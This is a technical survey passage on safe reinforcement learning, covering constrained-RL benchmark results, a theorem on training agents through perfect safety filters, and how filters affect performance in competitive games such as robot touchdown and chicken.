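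In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, returns diminish much as the theory predicts. From the strictest setting to the loosest, each extra unit of cost adds 3.1, then 2.3, then 1.4 units of reward. The results for Precipice Plunge don't fit the theory. The agent trained with a penalty of 0.5 earned a reward of 442 at a cost of 399. Using the 0.1 agent in 97 episodes out of 100 and the 2.0 agent in the other three would earn about 597 at a cost of 396. Since this mixture earns about a third more reward at a slightly lower cost, the true trade-off curve must be far above the 0.5 agent's result at that budget.

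The sweep also shows why a fixed charge is a poor way to meet a budget. In the driving example, any charge between 10 and 40 leads to brisk driving, and raising it from 39 to 41 switches the car to careful driving. No charge reliably produces the even mixture of the two that a budget of 0.05 requires. In Precipice Plunge, the cost similarly falls from 399 to 2 when the charge rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Tomilin and colleagues concluded that PPOCost can find many trade-offs with enough manual tuning but cannot satisfy a given budget.

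The error seems to be especially large at very strict settings. Remedy Rush agents with a penalty weight of 2.0 collected nothing, although they could have picked up health items without penalty by avoiding the harmful ones. When any violation brought an immediate penalty, PPOLag earned almost no reward in five of the six HASARD tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since an agent penalized for every early mistake learns to do nothing before it can learn to do the task safely. The failure of Slater's condition probably adds to the problem. When the budget is zero, PPOLag raises its penalty weight after every violation and never lowers it.

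In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained. This matches the driving example, where each unit of tightening loses more reward when the budget is already strict. But worse learning at strict budgets would produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

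### How much better training recovers

If poor learning causes part of an apparent trade-off, changing only how the agent learns should raise its reward at the same cost. CRAX is designed so that a more refined strategy can earn more reward within the cost budget, and its tuning experiments show this happening. In Point Push, where the robot must push a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPOLag's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, and its cost stayed at about 25.

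In the main experiments, PPO ignored the budget and earned about 38 points more than PPOLag on this task, at a cost of 228. Changing one training setting therefore gained more reward than ignoring the budget did. PPO might also improve with the same change, so this does not show that the budget has no effect on reward. The tuning runs used only three seeds, and Point Push is one of the noisier tasks, but the same change also more than doubled the rewards of PPOPID and P3O.

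The order of training matters too. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues compared agents that trained only on the hardest level with agents that worked up through the levels in the same total number of steps. The agents that worked up through the levels earned a reward of 18.8 instead of 6.7 in Remedy Rush and 15.3 instead of 11.5 in Collateral Damage, while costs stayed around 4 to 5. In CRAX, however, working up through the levels helped on some tasks but not in Point Goal.

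Giving an agent more options can make it do worse. HASARD normally restricts the agent to a few dozen useful button combinations. When PPOLag had the game's full set of controls, its reward in Precipice Plunge fell from 147 to 41. The reward fell because the learning problem became harder, since the full set allows everything the smaller one does and the best possible trade-off between reward and safety therefore cannot have worsened.

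SafeOR-Gym gives the most direct measurement of the shortfall. Its tasks are mostly deterministic planning problems, so Ramanujam and colleagues could use a conventional optimisation program to find the best possible plan that breaks no constraint. In effect, this gives the true height of the curve at a cost of zero. One task is to schedule five power generators for a day as cheaply as possible:

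| Method | Operating expense | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 197,258 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 220,312 | 0 |
| SACPID | 221,922 | 41.7 |
| SACLag | 298,228 | 153.1 |
| P3O | 556,101 | 0 |

(SACLag and SACPID adjust a charge for violations, like PPOLag and PPOPID, but use a different learning algorithm.)

Neither FOCOPS nor P3O broke any constraints, but FOCOPS spent 12% more than necessary, while P3O spent almost three times as much as necessary. Nearly two-thirds of P3O's spending came from its learning method, so its result alone could make the constraints look much more expensive than they are. SACPID and SACLag broke constraints and still did worse than FOCOPS.

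The algorithms did worse on other tasks in the suite. In two that involve scheduling a chemical plant, none got its constraint cost below 71, against a budget of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the problem is all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to assign a machine to a job, because a tiny change in the action can suddenly make a plan impossible. These algorithms improve policies in small steps, so they handle such jumps badly.

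A different design can also recover some of the loss. Yang and colleagues split the Safety Gym pushing task between a learned policy, which chooses where the robot should go next, and a planner, which finds a route there that avoids the obstacles. The learned policy never has to balance reward against cost, because the planner handles safety. On the harder version of the task, with the Point robot, this design pushed the box to the goal in 57% of episodes at an average cost of 0.00. Constrained policy optimisation, an established method that builds the budget into each learning update, succeeded in 40% at a cost of 27.4. The new design was better on both measures, so the older method's results were not the best available trade-off.

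The design has advantages that the older methods lacked. It assumes that obstacles stand still and that a sensor reports their approximate positions, and it uses about 0.08 seconds per decision, compared with 0.0002 for the others. Reward also rose, from 4.3 to 10.0, when one robot's planner received exact obstacle positions instead of noisy estimates, and the safety cost remained zero. This differs from better learning because more accurate sensing raises the agent's true trade-off curve. An owner thinking of loosening a threshold can therefore try better training and better sensors first.

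### Opponents and rare disasters

Few of these tasks resemble a contest. The targets in Collateral Damage move back and forth between fixed points, and the hazards in most Safety-Gymnasium tasks are stationary or follow set paths. Nothing in these tasks exploits the agent's caution. Safety-Gymnasium includes some tasks with several agents, but CRAX leaves out multi-agent methods, and SafeOR-Gym lists multi-agent problems as future work. Testing a filter against a rival that adapts requires something like the robot game that Wu and colleagues study.

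In a competitive task, the trade-off curve would vary with the opponent, because a policy's average cost depends on whom the agent faces. The performance an agent loses to a given threshold may therefore differ from one opponent to another.

The benchmarks also measure total reward rather than wins, which can understate how much a budget would hurt an agent in a contest. In one recorded episode of Point Goal, PPO reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent that drove around most of the hazards reached 31. That is only a 6% loss of reward, but the constrained agent would have lost a contest to reach the most goals.

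Benchmarks also usually measure only the finished policy, so they miss unsafe behavior during training. On the humanoid speed task in CRAX, P3O's final policy was within the budget, but its average cost during training was more than twice the budget. This is harmless in a simulator, but a team that trained a real car this way would have to pay for the crashes.

The budget is also a weak guarantee because it limits only the average number of violations. An agent that commits 25 minor violations in every episode has the same average as one that spends all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 inside a hazard and commits none in the rest. The difference may not matter for a robot brushing against an obstacle, but for a trading firm the first pattern means small daily losses and the second means bankruptcy.

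A limit on average cost can still give some protection against disaster if the budget is small enough. If each violation adds at least 1 to an episode's cost, then by Markov's inequality the chance of any violation in an episode is at most the expected cost, so a budget of 0.01 keeps that chance to 1% or less. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* likewise uses a constraint on an average to train policies that stay safe with a chosen probability. But the usual budget of 25 gives an upper bound of 25 on the chance of a violation, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

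## When a filter costs performance and when it does not

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues proved that an agent using a filter that prevents every failure can perform as well as the best policy that never fails. The filter has to be perfect, and the agent has to train and compete with the same filter running.

### The theorem

Let $\Omega^*$ be the safe set. In a state $s$ inside it, an action is safe if every state that could follow is also in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of these actions. The best safe policy has the highest expected discounted return among policies that choose only safe actions. Any policy that sometimes chooses an unsafe action has some chance of leaving $\Omega^*$ and then failing.

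Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the agent performs in state $s$ when it proposes $a$ and the filter is $\phi$. With a perfect filter, $\phi(s,a)$ is always in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is safe.

During training, the agent proposes an action $a$ but receives the reward and next state that the filtered action $\phi(s,a)$ produces. The learning algorithm therefore treats the filter as part of the environment. We call the task in this combined environment the filtered problem.

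The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves the safe set, even early in training when its choices are almost random. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered problem. Third, if a policy's return in the filtered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. As training continues and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this shortfall in return also shrinks to zero.

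The safety claim follows directly, because training starts in the safe set and every filtered action keeps the agent there. Convergence carries over because the filtered problem is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, with fixed rules and bounded rewards. (Conditions such as sufficient exploration must still hold.)

A car that can brake, coast or accelerate may reach a state where only accelerating would leave the safe set. The filter then replaces accelerating with braking, so the agent's three actions lead to only two outcomes. A driver who knew which actions were safe would be choosing between the same two.

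This holds in general, since a perfect filter never produces an unsafe action and can produce every safe one. If $V(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$ in the filtered problem, then

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The right-hand side is the equation for the best safe policy. Because the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, only one bounded function $V$ can satisfy it, so the two problems have the same best return. Running a policy through the filter also produces the same actions and rewards as the filtered problem does, so a policy that is nearly optimal there is nearly optimal among safe policies.

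If the filter also blocked coasting, the agent would have only one outcome left, and the equality could fail.

### The experiment

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a small simulated car. In Goal, the car must drive to a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall, and crossing the wall is a violation.

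The car's sensors supply at least 40 numbers at each step, far too many to calculate the safe set exactly. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to estimate the safety value and to act as the fallback. Their value-based filter relied on the estimated value. Their rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and checked whether the car would almost stop.

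They trained a policy through each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they also ran constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and an unfiltered SAC whose episodes ended at any violation. Each method used five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, because its estimates contain errors, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered agents earned about the same return, and CPO matched it only after much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than the others.

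The filtered agent did better because it learned better, not because the filter raised the best possible return. A safe policy never triggers the rule that ends an episode, so it earns the same return with or without the filter. The best return available to unfiltered SAC is therefore at least as high as the best safe return. Oh et al. suggest that the filter helped the agent learn by keeping it from wasting time on unsafe attempts.

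The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the filter. The fallback was trained separately for two million steps, at least 13 times as many as the policies were, and the violation counts do not include those steps.

A larger limitation is that the circle lies inside the wall, so a safe car can follow it the whole way. The experiment supports the theorem, but safety and reward conflict less sharply in it than in the hardest version of Point Circle, where the circle lay outside the permitted area.

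### Where the premises fail

The theorem requires the agent to start in the safe set, which must not be empty. A car 50 metres from a wall at 30 metres per second has already lost, and a filter has no safe action to offer it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a filter that then picks the action with the least predicted harm. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that must keep out of a region representing a person:

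| Task | Safe rate without filter | Safe rate with filter | Return without filter | Return with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking near the region | 80.4% | 99.95% | 2,428 | 2,365 |
| The same, after a push | 21.5% | 85.5% | 123 | 80 |

The filter reduced the walking robot's return by less than 3%. After a push, it reduced the return by 35%, because it sometimes made the robot fall over to avoid a person.

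The safe set can also become empty, because an action counts as safe only if every possible next state is safe, however improbable. The designer therefore has to exclude some physically possible events from the model, such as a rival's sudden swerve. A rival that adapts also violates the assumption of fixed rules, so Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two players.

The performance guarantee holds only in the limit, for an algorithm that finds the best policy. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, built a small navigation task in which the simulator undoes any move into a forbidden region, much as a filter would, and records a cost of 1. Only two of the five algorithms they tested had any runs that ended on the best safe route.

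For contests, the theorem's most important premise is that the filtered agent is compared with the best *safe* policy, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. A perfect filter would block the last-lap lunge described earlier. The filtered car would then do as well as the best safe policy, in line with the theorem, but win far less often than a car that could make the lunge.

### Three parts of the handicap

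The theorem suggests a way to divide up a filter's handicap, although Oh and colleagues do not do this themselves. Suppose an agent has learned $\pi^*$, the best policy when nothing restricts it, and its owner then adds a filter $\phi$. Let

- $J^*$ be the return of $\pi^*$ without the filter,
- $J_{\text{safe}}$ the return of the best safe policy,
- $J_\phi$ the best return that any policy can earn through this filter, and
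- $J(\pi^*,\phi)$ the return of $\pi^*$ run through it.

The handicap is then

$$J^*-J(\pi^*,\phi)=\underbrace{(J^*-J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{constraint}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}}-J_\phi)}_{\text{conservatism}}+\underbrace{(J_\phi-J(\pi^*,\phi))}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

If the filter prevents every failure, none of the three terms is negative. A perfect filter makes the conservatism term zero, and training through the filter brings the mismatch term to zero in the limit.

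More accurate models and sensors can therefore reduce conservatism, and better training can reduce mismatch. Better engineering cannot recover the performance lost to the constraint itself while the car, the task and the definition of failure stay the same. To recover that performance, the owner has to accept some chance of failure or change one of those three things.

In practice, no agent has learned the best policy exactly, so a measured mismatch also includes ordinary learning error. The split counts only lost performance and leaves out the benefit of preventing crashes.

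### A filter that underestimates the brakes

Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s², but its filter assumes 6 m/s². At a distance $d$ from a wall, the filter limits the car's speed to $\sqrt{2ad}$, where $a$ is the assumed braking. At 50 metres, the limit is 24.5 m/s instead of 28.3 m/s, so the filter slows the car by 13% even though the higher speed is safe.

Suppose the car is racing towards a corner instead of a wall, and must slow from 30 metres per second to 10 to take it. With the correct figure, it can start braking 50 metres before the corner. The filter makes it start at 66.7 metres and brake more gently, which loses 0.28 seconds. Over a lap with ten such corners, the car loses 2.8 seconds to a rival with the same brakes and a filter that uses the correct figure.

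Raising the assumed braking to 8 recovers all of this loss. If the owner raises it further, to 9, the filter allows 30 metres per second at 50 metres from the wall. The car is then even faster but, as in the earlier braking example, can no longer stop before the wall. Lap times keep improving as the assumed braking rises past the correct value, so the owner cannot tell from them when the filter has stopped being conservative and started allowing crashes.

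The engineers may also have chosen 6 because the car brakes at 8 on a dry road but only 6 on a wet one, and the filter cannot distinguish the two. A filter set to 8 would let the car hit the wall at 14 metres per second in the wet. A sensor that measures grip would remove the performance loss on dry roads without adding danger on wet ones.

### All three parts in one experiment

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test simple enough to solve exactly. A mass moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the agent earns most by getting as close to the edge as it can, or by crossing it. The safe rates cover only starts from which safety was possible:

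| Policy and filter | Return | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained through an exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained through a learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, policy not trained through it | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Policy trained through a simplified filter, strict setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained through a simplified filter, loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |

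The policy trained through the exact filter performed almost as well as the best safe controller, as the theorem predicts. With the learned filter, performance was 10 points lower when the policy was trained without it. Most of that drop probably came from the mismatch between training without the filter and running with it, although the learned filter was also less reliable in those runs.

The simplified filter ignores the limit on acceleration. At its strict setting, the agent's return was 22 points below the best safe controller's, mostly because the filter was too conservative. Loosening the filter raised the return by 54 points. The first 22 points closed that gap, and the other 32 came from crossing the edge in every episode. The constraint therefore lowers the return by at least 32 points, which no safe design could recover.

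### Training with the filter on

A policy trained without a filter keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides. It can end up in situations it never encountered in training, or repeatedly push against the filter, which makes the controls jerk back and forth.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured a filter's effect on performance with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight that extends slightly beyond the permitted area. A policy trained without the filter had a return of 222.1 out of a possible 250. Adding the filter afterwards cut this to 200.2, while a policy trained with the filter had a return of 214.1. Training with the filter recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, but the exact share is uncertain because returns varied by about 14 to 17 points between runs.

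The full method used the filter during training, penalised the policy for each correction and started episodes only from states the filter could keep safe. Most of the gain came from teaching the policy about the limits at all, which a simpler method also did. A policy trained without the filter but with a small penalty for breaking the limits earned 210.3 once the filter was on. Flights with a real drone showed the same pattern, with returns of 263.5 for the policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, 311.7 with the simple penalty and 316.1 with the full method.

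Mismatch can be much larger than this. On a Safety Gym task, Zhang and colleagues' policy scored 19.2 when trained through the filter and 9.0 when trained without it.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found a similar problem in a real robot arm controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to move a sponge past an obstacle and into a basket. Without a filter, one model succeeded in 6 of 20 trials but hit the obstacle in all 20. With a filter, it hit nothing but succeeded only once. A second model did about equally well with the filter (8 successes) and without it (7).

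Huang and colleagues then retrained both models, without the filter, on the same number of human demonstrations but with more varied paths to the basket. When the models were tested with the filter on, success rose to between 13 and 15 trials out of 20. A safe route to the basket had therefore existed before the retraining, and the models had failed because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the original demonstrations did not cover.

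A filter can also make training harder. Suppose it caps a car's speed at 28 metres per second and the best speed is 25. If the policy proposes 30 or 40, the car drives at 28 and earns the same reward. The equal rewards give the algorithm no signal that 30 was the better proposal, or that a lower speed would be better still. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and show that it can stall learning, even though the best possible return stays the same.

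The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. It helped in most of Markgraf and colleagues' tests. The exception was a navigation task in which the shortest route passes close to obstacles, where the penalty slightly lowered the performance of one of the two algorithms. This is a concern for contests because a penalty that discourages an agent from triggering the filter also keeps it away from the limit of what the filter allows, and many contests are won near that limit.

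### Agents that depend on their filter

An agent trained with a filter may never learn to be safe without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) and found that some of them came to depend on the filter. (Run time assurance is the aerospace term for a safety filter.) In one set of runs, a simulated spacecraft docked successfully 92% of the time with its filter on and 34% with it off. Other agents, trained with a filter based on a precomputed safe region, succeeded 85% of the time with it on and 83% with it off. Even within a single setup, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed. In *SAFTER* (2026), a navigation policy trained with a filter succeeded 99.7% of the time with it and 95.1% without it.

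Penalising corrections makes dependence less likely. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their simulated drone with four different penalty weights:

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter was almost useless without it. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average but lowered performance by about 3 points, and a weight of 100 lowered it by 12.

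The theorem assumes that the filter stays on, and in that case an agent's dependence on it does no harm. But an owner who switches the filter off to win more may make the agent worse at the task as well as less safe. Without the filter, even the drones that kept their full return broke their safety limits.

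## Filters against an opponent

The single-agent theorem assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed. An opponent, however, changes its play when it finds a weakness, and a filter can be such a weakness. If a robot always backs away from contact, an opponent who notices can force it to retreat by walking straight at it. How much a filter hurts an agent's performance in a contest therefore depends on its results against the opponent best able to beat it, as well as against the opponents it actually meets.

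### Value and exploitability

In a *Markov game*, two players act at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. The game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's expected return when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The first player wants $J$ to be high and the second wants it to be low. Under standard conditions it makes no difference which of them has to commit to a policy first, and the game has a single *value*:

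$$V^*=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium policy is sure of at least the value, whoever the opponent is. *Exploitability* is how far a policy falls below the value when the opponent plays its best reply:

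$$\text{expl}(\pi_1)=V^*-\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper, so this policy has an exploitability of 0.25. It breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random. A policy with good average results can still have a weakness that nobody has looked for.

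### The theorem for two players

Wu and colleagues extended the single-agent theorem to zero-sum games. Each player has its own failure set and its own safe set, which now contains the states from which that player can avoid failure for ever *whatever the other player does*. An action is safe if it keeps the player in this set whatever action the opponent takes. Both players have perfect filters, and play starts in a state that is safe for both.

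The filtered game is the two-player version of the filtered problem. By the theorem, if the players take their policies from an equilibrium of this game and run them through the same filters in the original game, neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy.

Suppose the players' policies are an equilibrium of the filtered game, but one player could gain by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter leaves every action of that policy unchanged, so the player could make the same switch in the filtered game and gain there too. This contradicts the assumption that the policies are an equilibrium of that game.

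The theorem covers only opponents who also commit to safe policies, so an unfiltered player can still exploit a filtered one. Suppose two evenly matched robots each win half their games in a safe equilibrium, and one discovers an unsafe sprint that ends in a touchdown 60% of the time and a fall 40% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover the sprint, but if a fall is no worse than any other defeat, sprinting raises that robot's chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

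A player who commits a violation also loses the game at once. This limits what a reckless opponent can gain, since the sprint would no longer be worthwhile if it led to a fall more than half the time. The penalty also requires a rule for assigning blame. In Wu and colleagues' robot game, if the two robots collide, the one closing faster on the other loses. Without such a rule, a collision could be bad for both players, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

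Many contests lack these features. A racing driver who pushes a rival off the track may go on to win, and a collision on a public road can hurt everyone involved.

### Why a ban on your own moves cannot help

In the formula for the value, a filter on the first player removes some of the policies from the outer maximum. The best of the remaining policies cannot be better than the best of the full set, so the value to that player falls or stays the same. A filter on the second player removes some of the replies that could hurt the first player, so the value to the first player rises or stays the same.

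Rock-paper-scissors shows the size this effect can have. Suppose a rule bans rock:

| Who may not play rock | Value to the first player |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 |
| The first player | −1/3 |
| The second player | +1/3 |
| Both players | 0 |

When only the first player cannot play rock, the opponent can play scissors without risk of losing. The first player's best plan is to play paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time, which still loses a third of a point per round on average. When neither player can play rock, both play scissors and draw.

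In a zero-sum game, $V^*$ is the best result an agent could guarantee. A trained policy guarantees $V^*$ minus its exploitability, which is often large. A filter does not raise $V^*$, but it can make learning easier, so that training ends with a less exploitable policy. A filtered agent can therefore do better than an unfiltered one, which probably explains the results of the touchdown experiment.

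### The touchdown experiment

Touchdown is a game for two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. In the symmetric version, they start at opposite ends and each tries to reach the other's line first. In the asymmetric version, an attacker must reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses.

Wu and colleagues trained their robots with a two-stage method called Safety to Competence (S2C). In the first stage, which leaves out touchdowns, a fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary learns to make it fail. A neural network also learns to estimate how safe each action is. The resulting filter searches for the safe action closest to the one proposed and uses the fallback if it finds none.

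In the second stage, both robots learn to win with their filters on. They play in 8,192 simulated environments at once. In about 35% of these, the opponent comes from a stock of earlier policies, so that the robot doesn't learn to beat only one style of play. The selection favors policies that win about half the time.

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with eight baselines. Four learned safety and the task together: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian (the PPOLag of the earlier benchmarks), early termination (which ended a training game at any violation) and reward penalty (which subtracted points for each violation). The other four were the same policies with S2C's filter added after training. Wu and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds, using the same learning algorithm, network design and schedule as S2C's second stage. Each method then played 3,900 games against each of the others.

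S2C won 76.5% of its symmetric games with a safe rate of 90.0%, and 77.5% of its asymmetric games with a safe rate of 87.9%. The table shows how adding the filter changed each baseline:

| Baseline | Symmetric wins | Symmetric safe rate | Asymmetric wins | Asymmetric safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
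| CPO | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, the filter raised every baseline's safe rate, by as much as 22.4 percentage points, and three of the four baselines won slightly more often. In the asymmetric game, three of the four won less often. Early termination had the largest drop in win rate, 22.1 points, while its safe rate hardly changed. Since violations were about as common as before, most of its extra losses were probably games in which the robot stayed safe but the opponent outplayed it or time ran out.

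Wu and colleagues attribute the baselines' losses to their never having trained with the filter. This is consistent with the size of the losses in the asymmetric game, which involves more close contact. CPO may have improved because it broke a rule in more than half its games without the filter, so it had the most to gain from fewer violations.

These win rates are averages over a shared pool of opponents, so a different pool would give different numbers. The nine methods' rates average 50% in each game because a win for one is a defeat for another. Early termination's win rates varied by 12.5 points between seeds in the asymmetric game, so its exact loss is uncertain.

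Wu and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, for the symmetric game. S2C scored 139, and the runner-up, the filtered reward-penalty policy, scored 37. With that gap, S2C should beat the runner-up about 64% of the time.

The exploitability estimate takes the strongest opponent in the pool for each policy and subtracts the policy's win rate from that opponent's. The difference averaged 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the baselines. This means S2C's strongest opponents won about 56% of their games against it, while the baselines' strongest opponents won 77% to 88%. S2C held up well even though the pool included policies with no safety filter.

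True exploitability could be much higher, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat each finished policy. The comparison is also biased towards S2C, because the baselines had to play against S2C's own policies in the pool. S2C's average win rate of 76.5% is already a net win rate of 0.53, so much of the baselines' measured exploitability may come from their losses to S2C.

Wu and colleagues noticed that feints and sudden stop-and-turn moves appeared earlier in S2C's training. They think this is because the filter brakes or steadies the robot when it gets into trouble, so the policy can use its practice to learn to win rather than to avoid falling. Some baseline runs settled into timid play or fixed gaits that particular opponents could exploit. However, S2C had an extra training stage to learn the filter.

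### Ten trials against a person

The final test put a real robot against a human opponent in the asymmetric game, with ten trials per role for S2C and each unfiltered baseline:

| Method | Touchdowns in attack | Attacks without a violation | Successful defences | Defences without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
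| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

CPO's defence was fully safe but useless, because it wandered across the field and never contested the attacker at close range. S2C's lead over early termination is only two touchdowns and one defence, which could easily be luck. Its lead over the other three is more convincing.

The person also moved faster against S2C than against any other method in both roles. This suggests that S2C was harder to play against, though a person's effort can vary for other reasons. The person's movements were unlike any in the training games. The filter did not stop every violation, so the theorem, which requires perfect filters, does not strictly apply. Wu and colleagues list a guarantee for imperfect filters as an open problem.

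### The game of chicken

In a zero-sum game, losing an option can hurt an agent only as much as the option was worth. When a crash hurts both sides, an opponent can also exploit the knowledge that the agent will do anything to avoid one.

The standard model is the *game of chicken*. Two drivers head for the same narrow gap, and each chooses to yield or go. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row:

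| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the other driver goes with probability $p$. Yielding earns $-p$ on average, and going earns $(1-p)-10p=1-11p$. The two are equal when $p=0.1$. In the symmetric equilibrium, then, each driver goes 10% of the time and earns −0.1 on average, and they crash in 1% of encounters. (There are two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes and the other always yields.)

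If one driver has a filter that blocks "go" whenever a crash is possible, and the other driver knows this, the other driver goes every time and earns 1, while the filtered driver earns −1. The filter prevents all crashes but makes the filtered driver's average payoff ten times worse.

Making crashes worse does not remove this problem. If each driver loses $C$ in a crash instead of 10, the same calculation gives $p=1/C$. Each driver earns $-1/C$, and the chance of a crash is $1/C^2$. With $C=1{,}000$, a crash happens once in a million encounters and each driver earns −0.001, while the driver who always yields still earns −1. So as crashes get worse, a smaller risk is enough to hold the other driver back, and the difference in earnings between taking that risk and taking none grows.

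Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by visibly giving up some of its options. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer yield, so a rival who sees this has to yield instead. By the earlier argument, giving up options never helps in a zero-sum game. A safety filter is also a commitment, but it commits the agent to yielding, which is what its rival wants.

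A weaker commitment is enough to win. If an agent is known to go 11% of the time, its rival loses 0.21 on average by going and 0.11 by yielding, so a sensible rival always yields. The agent then earns 0.11 on average, and there are no crashes. However, a filter that guards against the worst possible rival would block the plan, because a rival that always goes would crash into the agent 11% of the time. The danger depends on how many rivals are sensible, and a drunk driver or a small child may not be.

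### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this game to city streets. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. The risk of a careless driver deters them even when no driver intends a threat. A self-driving car that reliably brakes removes this deterrent. As long as the car has room to stop, pedestrians can step out whenever they like, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane.

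Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another, since each can count on the other to brake. If a city wants to save passengers' time, it could fence off the road and enforce the rules against jaywalking. A city more concerned with pedestrians' time might not see the car's disadvantage as a problem, and could accept the change and design its streets around people on foot.

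Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, turned chicken into a model that a vehicle can use while driving. In *Sequential Chicken*, a car and a pedestrian approach a crossing point over a series of turns. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move one square or two. Let $y$ and $x$ be the number of squares each still has to cover. The value of a position is the equilibrium value of a small game whose payoffs are the values of the four possible next positions:

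$$v_{y,x}=\text{value of}\begin{bmatrix}v_{y-1,x-1}&v_{y-1,x-2}\\ v_{y-2,x-1}&v_{y-2,x-2}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The calculation works backwards from the end, where each player has either crossed, losing some time, or collided. When the two players are equally far from the crossing point, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to. Once one slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

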